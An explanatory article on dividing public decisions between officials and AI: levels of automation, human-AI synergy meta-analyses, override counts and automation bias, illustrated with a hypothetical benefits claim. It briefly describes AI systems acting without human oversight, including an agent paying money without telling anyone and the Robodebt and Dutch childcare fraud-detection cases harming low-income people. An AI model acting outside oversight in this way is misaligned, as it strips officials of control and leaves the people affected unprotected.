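# Human-machine collaboration in governance: dividing decisions between people and AI while keeping human authority

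## What does it mean to divide a public decision between a person and a machine?

In human-machine collaboration in governance, officials and computer systems share public decisions. A tax office may use software to choose which returns an inspector examines. A judge may read a risk score before setting bail, and a benefits agency may let a program pay simple claims and pass difficult ones to staff. Governments do this largely to save time and money, and sometimes also because the software predicts better than their staff. But a public decision binds people who cannot choose another provider, and many of them expect someone to be accountable for the decision and to have been able to decide differently.

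The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. A single public decision involves several such functions, so "did a machine decide this?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

### The systems in government use

Statistical scores are the oldest kind of machine aid in public decisions. A formula takes recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, and returns a number, such as the rate at which similar defendants missed a court date. Much of the field research on courts and agencies is about these scores, and its results may not apply to newer systems.

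A language-model assistant summarises files, drafts letters or answers questions in ordinary language, and the official decides what to do with the result. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Gray Barrett of the US State Department estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people an average of about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

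An agent is a language model with access to other software. It can look up records, fill in forms and send messages, and it may take many steps before anyone checks its work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), a trade outlet's October round-up, lists permits, benefits claims and document validation among the tasks for agents. At the Washington conference, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts. He wants the tools to do the work and then report back, under conditions that Will also recorded: minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks. These security conditions would protect the department better than they would protect an applicant whose case an agent got wrong.

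In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs made a more limited promise, that AI would not replace its human claims processors, while Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, relayed complaints from some employees that claims-processing technologies were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

Applicants have AI tools too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which submissions to government surged because AI made them easier to write. AI may not be the cause in every case, since only some of the twelve services whose volumes the paper plots show a surge that begins around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Still, some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and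 an office facing such a rise has an obvious reason to hand more of its work to software.

Outsiders cannot easily see how far agencies have gone. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the British campaign group Open Rights Group counted about 1,500 UK public contracts for AI in September 2026, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and complained that the public cannot tell how life-changing decisions are made. The contract total doesn't show this either, because it doesn't identify which parts of a decision the software performs.

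### Four stages of a decision

In a hypothetical claim for unemployment benefit, the applicant writes that a warehouse dismissed her. The employer's return to the tax office lists her as having resigned, and under the rules people who resign must wait twelve weeks for their money.

The usual way to divide such a decision into parts comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They separated information acquisition, information analysis, the selection of a decision or action, and its implementation. In the warehouse case, a person or a machine has to fetch the wage records and the employer's return. The next step is to work out whether the evidence points to a dismissal or a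 resignation. The agency then has to choose between paying, refusing and asking for more evidence, and finally send the money or the letter.

In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. One agency might automate the gathering of information and leave the rest to an officer. Another might have an officer interview the claimant, weigh the evidence and decide, and use a program only to make the payment. Both could truthfully say they use automation in benefit decisions, though they use it for quite different tasks.

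Automating the early stages can also largely determine the later ones. If the software retrieves only the employer's return, and its summary begins "resigned voluntarily", the officer is still free to choose, but most of the available conclusions point one way. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, makes this point about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. People who keep the authority to decide often rely on output from processes they cannot inspect, and a scheme that records only who performs which task misses that influence.

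### Five levels, and who can change the outcome

The stages identify which part of the work the machine does, and the level of automation describes how much of the decision it carries out before a person can intervene. Researchers have proposed scales with four levels, ten levels and more. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses five, meant for managers and lawyers with little technical training, and *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) applies them to public policy. The warehouse claim would be handled differently at each level.

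1. The machine offers options. It lists three courses (pay now, refuse for twelve weeks, ring the employer) and the officer picks one or does something else. This is decision support, and he determines the outcome.
2. The machine acts on approval. It proposes a refusal and waits for the officer to agree. He can still reject it. But the selecting has moved to the software, which presents only the option it ranks best, and the telephone call may never cross his mind.
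3. The machine acts unless vetoed. The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. He can change the outcome if he reaches the file in time.
4. The machine acts and then informs. The officer reads in a log that the letter has gone. He can at most reverse the refusal, perhaps after the claimant has missed her rent.
5. The machine acts alone. Nobody at the agency hears of the refusal. Only the claimant is placed to change anything, by appealing, and she first has to notice that the employer's return is wrong.

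The largest step is probably from level 2 to level 3. If the officer is ill or swamped, nothing happens at level 2, but at level 3 the refusal takes effect. The claimant appears in none of the definitions. They cover only what the operator may do and what he knows, so a right of appeal could exist or be missing at any level.

Van Rooy adds a psychological layer. Each level, on this account, invites its own errors of judgement and calls for its own remedy.

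| Level | Policy example | Likely error | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing between a park, a commercial centre and housing | Clinging to the first option, to prior beliefs or to a recent memory | A wide range of options, with explanations |
| 2 | Approving AI control of traffic lights | Overconfidence, or automation bias (following machine advice in place of one's own judgement) | Risk warnings, training, independent verification |
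| 3 | Environmental rules that update themselves | Leaving the default alone, partly to avoid blame | Rotating defaults, active confirmation |
| 4 | A vaccination strategy already in force | Hindsight, automation bias | Review afterwards, prompts to question the system |
| 5 | Interest rates that follow economic indicators | Losing touch with how the system works | Performance reports, simulation training |

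These pairings are reasoned guesses, since Van Rooy collected no new data. They are also not quite consistent, because the article places anchoring, the pull of the first option, at level 1 in one passage and at level 2 in another. To address the weakness of the veto at level 3, the article proposes that an official actively confirm each critical decision, but this is level 2 and replaces the veto for those decisions. The article gives Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal as real cases of level 5. In both, automated fraud detection without proper oversight led to heavy debts for people who often had low incomes.

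Officials and journalists more often talk about "the loop". A person "in the loop" has to act before the decision takes effect, which covers levels 1 and 2. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and can step in, as at level 3. "Out of the loop" means level 5. Level 4, the arrangement that Rojas described, falls between "on" and "out" because the person learns what happened, but too late to prevent it. Some people use "over the loop" to mean the same as "on the loop". Others use it for a manager who sets the rules and thresholds, watches the totals and can withdraw the whole system, but never sees the warehouse claim.

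### From Fitts's list to its critics

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by comparing their abilities goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, produced under the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report surveyed "the kinds of things men can do better than present-day machines" (quoted in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*) and the reverse, and summarised the results in a list of 11 statements. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, short-term storage, calculation and doing many things at once. Engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

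Parts of the list are out of date; nobody would now assign long-term storage to people. That can be fixed by revising the list, which Fitts based on "present-day" machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, made a more serious objection to the method itself. They argued that handing a task to a machine transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what cannot capture the effect. They proposed asking instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

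Suppose the benefits agency automates every claim in which the claimant and the employer agree. The officer loses the dull half of his work and spends his day on disputes and some checking of the software. He also no longer sees the steady run of ordinary claims that would help him learn to recognize an odd return from an employer.

Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the stage model, largely agreed with this. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can place new coordination demands on the operator. They concluded that designers should judge each choice of stage and level by its effect on human performance, whereas Dekker and Woods abandoned allocation by substitution altogether. De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory of how to allocate functions, arguing that it meets the usual tests for one, including plausibility,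 simplicity and generality. Even if it does, a theory of who performs a task better may not explain how the job changes afterwards, and an agency needs to know both. More recently, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the aim of the whole tradition, arguing that Fitts's three remedies of training, design and automation served partly to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared with.

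### Agents that move between levels

Simmler and Frischknecht thought that levels of automation did not capture how independently the machine does its share, so they added a second scale, technical autonomy. The lowest level covers systems like a calculator, whose every step a user can trace. Systems at the second level have steps the user cannot see, those at the third may also answer the same input differently, those at the fourth also learn from experience, and those at the fifth also gather data from outside. This order fits the machine learning of 2020 better than it fits many present agents. A language model that searches the web but whose internal settings stay fixed after training gathers outside data without learning from its own cases, so it does not fit any level.

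Engin objects to fixed categories more generally. The same language model may supply background reading in one office and in effect decide cases in another, so a level can apply only to a particular use of the model. Developers also keep changing their models, so a system that an agency classified in January may behave differently in June. Agents can even shift the division of labour while they work, going ahead alone at one moment and handing a case back at the next. In the warehouse claim, an agent might fetch the tax records and mention it afterwards (level 4), ask permission to refuse (level 2), and pay an undisputed week of holiday money without telling anyone (level 5).

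Engin proposes three continuous scales instead of levels: who decides, how much human involvement the process needs, and who answers for the outcome. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Each scale has thresholds at which an old safeguard is no longer enough. For example, a tax office crosses one when it can no longer review every determination its software makes and has to audit samples instead. Systems can move in either direction along the scales. Several large platforms let AI take over most content moderation, then brought people back when wrongful removals damaged trust.

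The diagnosis is persuasive, but the proposed replacement is less finished. Engin concedes that no study has yet followed the framework through real deployments over time and that the three scales have no validated measures. The article also grants that categories offer clarity, which matters because a staff manual has to state who signs, and a position on a scale doesn't settle that. An agency could meet much of the objection to categories by recording a level for each action instead of each system. But those records still wouldn't reveal an officer who approves every refusal himself after reading only the agent's summary.

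### Authority, agency and legitimacy

That officer has kept the last word, but it is only one of three things at stake, and he has lost the other two.

Human authority is the legal and practical power of a person to decide, to override a machine and to stop it. Human agency is the capacity of officials, and of the people affected, to form their own judgement, act on it and change the outcome. An officer at level 2 who handles ninety claims a day and sees only a bare recommendation on the screen has full authority but very little agency, so he approves claims with little judgement of his own. A claimant can have a good deal of agency even when no official controls the first decision. Suppose the machine, at level 5, refuses her claim without an official's involvement, but the letter gives the reason and a telephone number, and she gets the refusal reversed within a day by providing a copy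 of her dismissal notice.

Legitimacy means the grounds on which people bound by a decision have reason to accept it, whether or not they do. If the officer has all the time and evidence he wants but refuses the claim without ever telling the claimant why, authority and his own agency are intact, but she still lacks a reason to accept the result. That remains true even if she shrugs and waits out the twelve weeks. Conversely, an annual pension increase under a formula that parliament has voted leaves officials no discretion, meaning no room to judge the individual case, yet hardly anyone would call it illegitimate for that reason.

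The literature does not always distinguish authority from legitimacy. Engin defines authority as the legitimate entitlement to act or decide, which makes it hard to describe an officer who lawfully holds a power and uses it badly. Simmler and Frischknecht do treat legitimacy separately. They write that judging whether a system is legitimate requires asking whether the task suits automation in the first place, a question their taxonomy does not settle. A system that sorts parking permits and one that removes children from their parents can stand at the same level of the taxonomy, so any case for reserving the second decision to a person must rest on something other than the level.

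## When does a person working with an AI decide better than either alone?

Officials often defend a human role in automated decisions by arguing that a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes. Researchers can test this by comparing the accuracy of decisions made by the person alone, by the AI alone, and by the person with the AI's help.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI performs better than the person alone, from synergy, where they perform better together than either does alone. Many researchers call synergy complementarity.

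A person working with an AI can do much worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital that compared only the two groups of physicians would conclude that the tool was harmless and perhaps slightly useful, and would miss that the model scored 16 points higher alone than physicians did with its help.

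The right standard depends on whether an agency may automate the decision. If the law requires an official to decide, augmentation is the right test of whether the software is worth having: does the official decide better with it than without it? An agency that could automate the decision can justify keeping the official on grounds of accuracy only if there is synergy, meaning that the official and the software together decide better than either alone.

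### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in October 2026. All the experiments used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), so the findings do not cover the simple risk scores that many courts and agencies use.

The researchers used Hedges' g to compare results measured in different units. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores, with a small downward correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose benefit officers working alone get 70 of 100 test claims right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the same officers average 75 with an AI, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers can use g to pool results on accuracy,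 speed and writing quality, but they can't convert a pooled g back into a number of wrongly refused claims.

On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether the combination outperformed both the person and the AI. In those experiments, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = -0.35, -0.52 to -0.18).

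The 2024 analysis found the same pattern with older technology. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted, and found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of -0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies. The later analysis found lower synergy, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so the difference is weak evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

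Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that whether the person or the AI was better alone best predicted whether the pair would outperform both. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks.

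| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Strong augmentation and negative synergy can occur together. In the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The 2026 analysis is consistent with the augmentation result, since people gained more from AI when it was the stronger party.

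The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was negative for decisions (-0.27) and positive for creating content (0.19), though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Much government work includes both, as when an officer refuses a claim and then drafts the letter. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks showed more augmentation and more synergy than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They tested each feature of the experiments separately, although the features overlap, and did not correct for the number of tests.

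The averages predict little about any particular office, because over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The synergy result shows less sign of this bias, though it shrinks to -0.20 when 8 outlying experiments out of 54 are dropped.

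AI agents carried out every stage of the 2026 review. They screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 on for full reading, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. A second agent, from a different developer's family of models, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks, which they call a sanity check, were just as small. The agents therefore seem to have copied the numbers reliably, but it is uncertain how many eligible studies they missed. It is somewhat reassuring that the result resembles the one from 2024, which people compiled by hand.

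### Counting good and bad overrides

An agency cannot tell from an average where its own staff gain or lose. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out what has to happen, case by case, for a person and an AI to complement each other. They consider questions with two possible answers, such as whether a knee is injured, and describe each case with three digits, which stand in order for the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. Each digit is 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In a case of type 101, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept to the first answer.

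They applied this to seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel growths with a real AI tool.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
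| 101 | Person rightly overrode the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | Person wrongly overrode the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person rightly gave way | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person wrongly gave way | 21 | 540 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

The conditions for synergy follow by subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001, and the AI is right in 111, 011, 010 and 110. Taking the second total from the first leaves:

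final decision − AI = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

The person's initial answer is right in 111, 101, 100 and 110, so the other comparison is:

final decision − person = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

The last bracket, which is the same in both lines, contains only cases in which the person and the AI agreed and the final decision differed from both. If that never happens, the bracket is zero, and there is synergy, meaning that the pair beats both the person and the AI alone, if and only if two conditions hold. Human correction, Pr(101) > Pr(010), means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic correction, Pr(011) > Pr(100), means that when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

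In the knee study, the radiologists' initial answers were right in 1,181 of 1,548 readings (76%), the AI's in 1,242 (80%) and the radiologists' final decisions in 1,196 (77%). Algorithmic correction held, because the radiologists gave way to the AI rightly 46 times and wrongly only 21 times. Human correction failed, because they made 202 useful overrides but 238 harmful ones. With the AI's help, they got 15 more readings right than they had initially, but still 46 fewer than the AI alone. They were not far from synergy, since giving way in 47 of the 238 harmful cases would have put them ahead of the AI.

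The endoscopists achieved synergy. They started at 0.77, the AI was at 0.73, and the final decisions reached 0.80. Both conditions held, with 954 good overrides against 251 bad ones and 827 good concessions against 540 bad ones. The endoscopists also changed an answer they had shared with the AI in 418 cases, which breaks the assumption behind the simple version of the theorem. These changes were right in 245 cases and wrong in 173, so the last bracket was negative and added to the gain. Campagner and colleagues prove separately that the two conditions are still enough for synergy when such changes help at least as often as they hurt.

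Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too much on a strong AI and intervene less, although synergy depends on their intervention.

The failures are real, but the counts do not fit that explanation. In all four datasets, clinicians got far more cases wrong by wrongly overriding the AI than by wrongly deferring to it: 238 against 21 for the knees, and 102 against 12, 649 against 75, and 350 against 61 in the other three. A hospital that acted on that explanation by urging staff to resist the AI more often could easily cause more errors.

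A simpler explanation is that the AI was right too often for the radiologists to improve accuracy by overriding it. They overrode it in 66% of the cases where it was wrong and 19% of the cases where it was right, so they were 3.4 times as likely to override bad advice as good. That is respectable judgement, but the AI was right about four times as often as it was wrong, so they had to be more than four times as likely for their overrides to improve accuracy. As an AI improves, the same official finds it harder to add accuracy by overriding it, because the required ratio rises to 19 when the AI is right 95% of the time and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time.

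A newer experiment with people from neither profession shows the same thing at a lower level of skill. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They had some sense of when it was wrong, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But because correct advice was three times as common, they overrode it in 20.8% of all trials and overrode wrong advice in 9.7%. Their final decisions were right in at most 64% of trials. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it, but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong stayed about the same.

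The subtraction can show an agency whether its losses come from too much deference to the machine or too little, which call for opposite remedies. It only accounts for results, so it can't be used to predict whether a new system will work. To use it, the agency has to record the official's judgment before the official sees the machine's answer, and later find out what the right answer was. In the warehouse claim, a file that contains only the signed refusal shows neither the official's initial judgment nor the right answer.

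### The objection that nobody had time to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such results understate how well people can do with AI. A radiologist or a benefits officer may work with a system for years, but the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, without practice, and never told them which answers were right. They had little chance to learn what the AI was bad at.

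The researchers re-examined all 74 papers in that analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results. Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and -0.17 without it. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them (-0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero.

The difference between having and not having feedback was larger when the AI also explained its output. Synergy was clearly negative (-0.31) when people received explanations without feedback. When they received both, it averaged 0.30, although the interval runs from -0.18 to 0.48 and the average is based on 24 results. A plausible reading is that explanations help once people have had a chance to learn which ones to believe.

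This evidence is only suggestive. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly. Their re-analysis also covers only the older studies, so it doesn't show how much feedback participants received in the 2026 experiments.

Learning might also help less than the argument suggests when the AI is the better party. In the three studies for which they had trial-by-trial data, the researchers found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. A person who learns only to follow the AI more often will approach its accuracy but can't exceed it. To do better than the AI alone, participants would have to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

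The objection may apply less to government. Berger and colleagues note that late, noisy or missing feedback obstructs learning, and many officials work under those conditions. The officer who refuses the warehouse claim learns he was wrong only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later and perhaps to a different department. If nobody tells him the result, the pessimistic laboratory studies may describe his situation quite well.

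### What a person can still add as the AI improves

If overriding the machine becomes harder to justify as its accuracy rises, a person must contribute something other than general competence, which could be information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In the warehouse claim, the claimant might provide similar information by mentioning in a telephone call that she has a dismissal letter.

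*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an information source as the reduction in expected loss that a perfect decision-maker could get from it. The value that AI adds for a person is then the value of the AI's and the person's information together, minus the value of what the person already knew. Likewise, an official adds to the AI only what its data do not already contain.

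More information can make a person's decisions worse, though it would never harm a perfect decision-maker's. This can happen through what the paper calls correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose the officer reads the employer's return, which lists a resignation, and suspects that the claimant resigned. The software, working from the same return, reports that she probably resigned. He now feels twice as sure, although he still has only one piece of evidence. According to Margondai and colleagues, radiologists in an experiment made a similar mistake by treating AI predictions as independent of their own. They also gave the AI predictions too little weight.

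In the model, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the person and the AI decide better together than either does alone, until the AI becomes very strong. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, working together is never best, and as the AI improves, the best choice changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In every case, the AI alone eventually decides best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

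That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the person never learns to discount shared evidence and that there is a single agreed measure of loss. Still, it exposes a weakness in the argument from private information, which is a stronger reason for a person to gather facts than for that person to decide. If the officer's advantage is that he can telephone the claimant, he could make the call, enter the answer in the file and let the software weigh it.

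Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which, roughly, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features before it produced the assessment. The AI's accuracy was 93% with their feedback and 87% without it, while therapists alone reached 75%. An official's judgement remains valuable where the relevant fact is hard to enter in a form, such as a claimant's evident confusion about what she had signed. Field research on child protection has also found that staff caught some errors in a statistical risk score.

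A person may also help simply by making different mistakes from the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a language model and committees of three people answered questions on topics such as deception and bias in AI systems. The model got 65.3% right and the committees 62.5%, but they were right on partly different questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 78%, compared with 75% when choosing between two language models, whose errors were more alike. Nobody always knows which to believe, so the actual gain depends on how well people judge which answer to trust, the skill that the radiologists lacked.

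Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely do without knowing how good the AI is, a common position since models change so often. They look for a rule that uses the AI's forecast and improves on the person's own under every quality of AI that the person considers possible. If the two parties' errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's forecast has at least some known minimum relation to the truth, such a rule exists. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, it exists only when

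γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest overlap in errors that the person thinks possible, and δ is the weakest relation between the AI's forecast and the truth (both measured as covariances). For a very good forecaster the noise share is close to zero, so even a small overlap rules out a guaranteed gain. A poor forecaster can be guaranteed a gain despite a larger overlap, but that gain comes mostly from replacing bad judgement, which the paper describes as a movement towards automation. In the paper's comparison of forecasts by people and language models, the errors tended to go in the same direction. Prompting a model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

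These comparisons count every error equally, which public agencies rarely should. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as bail and radiology, including a person may be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy, if the person prevents rare and very harmful errors. In the knee data, the radiologists' final decisions removed 203 of the AI's errors and introduced 249 new ones. The radiologists with AI still did better than the AI alone if the errors they removed were, on average, only about a quarter more harmful than those they introduced. We can't tell whether they were, because the counts don't distinguish missed injuries from false alarms.

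### Synergy as evidence of reliability

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) consider the position of the person who has to live with the decision. A claimant who has been refused can't rerun her case with the officer alone and the software alone. She can only ask whether the process behind the refusal usually gets such cases right. On their account, a record of people and software deciding better together than either alone is evidence that it does. That record should be weighed with evidence about whether the system predicts the right thing, whether staff know its typical failures, and whether anyone monitors it after an update.

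They argue that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who accepted every answer from an error-free AI would be part of a reliable process, even though the pair could not outperform the AI alone. Two poor decision-makers can achieve synergy by doing slightly better together while still being unreliable. A good average can also hide worse results for one group of claimants.

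A reduction in errors is also not always worth the extra staff time or delay that collaboration involves. They propose subtracting that time or delay from the reduction in errors, with the institution choosing how much weight to give it. In their example, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool nearly always agree. Each further round of comparison improves accuracy a little, but the examiner has to document it for court while other cases wait. For such reasons, they advise regulators not to make synergy a legal target, since agencies would then focus on meeting a yes-or-no measure and could neglect other considerations.

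The advice is sensible, but the account sets no fixed weights for the different kinds of evidence, so two regulators could apply it to the same agency and disagree. It also covers only whether a decision is likely to be correct, so an official who signed whatever a flawless system proposed would meet its standard. A claimant refused in this way would have good reason to believe the refusal was correct, even though no official had considered her case.

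## How far do people defer to machine advice, and how often do they wrongly reject it?

No agency's software is always right, so an agency's decisions depend partly on what officials do when the software is wrong. Some follow it anyway, an error called automation bias. Officials can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting correct advice or trusting it less than its accuracy warrants. Research on deference to machines began with studies of pilots, long before chatbots existed.

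### Acting on bad advice and missing what nothing flagged

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Some had only ordinary instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

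People with such an aid can make errors of commission, where they act on wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the system did not flag it. In the warehouse claim, the officer makes an error of commission if he accepts a recommendation to refuse although the claimant's dismissal letter is in the file. He makes an error of omission if the software fails to read the letter and raises no warning about conflicting evidence, and he passes the file without opening it.

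*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, so an agency that looked only at ordinary cases would have judged it favorably.

Limited attention explains much of this. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it usually works. They found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An officer with ninety claims a day has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect whatever goes wrong least often. But he is then least likely to be watching a reliable system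 when it fails. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

People may rely on a chatbot even before it has built a good record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. They tended to rely heavily on the model from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the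 time and the always-right one 38%.

Checking a recommendation also takes effort, while accepting it may take one click. Officials may also feel that they share responsibility with the machine. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes a theory that automation acts as a "moral buffer", making people feel less answerable because the machine seems to be in charge. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, perhaps because it is easier to question a recommendation on the screen than to look for a problem the screen doesn't show.

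### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The closest evidence to everyday benefits work comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. The questions were hard, because the researchers based them on mistakes that government eligibility workers commonly make.

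A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a language model's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could vary the share of correct ones from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right. Accuracy was 57% with a poor chatbot (53–73% accurate), 73% with a better one (80–93%) and 76% with the best (96–100%). Moving from the better chatbot to the best raised caseworkers' accuracy by only three points and left it at least 20 points below the chatbot's. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was never wrong still missed 35% of the answers.

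Wrong suggestions also did a lot of damage. For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so we can compare all three situations. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chatbot accuracy at which the gains from correct suggestions cancel the losses from wrong ones.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
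|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

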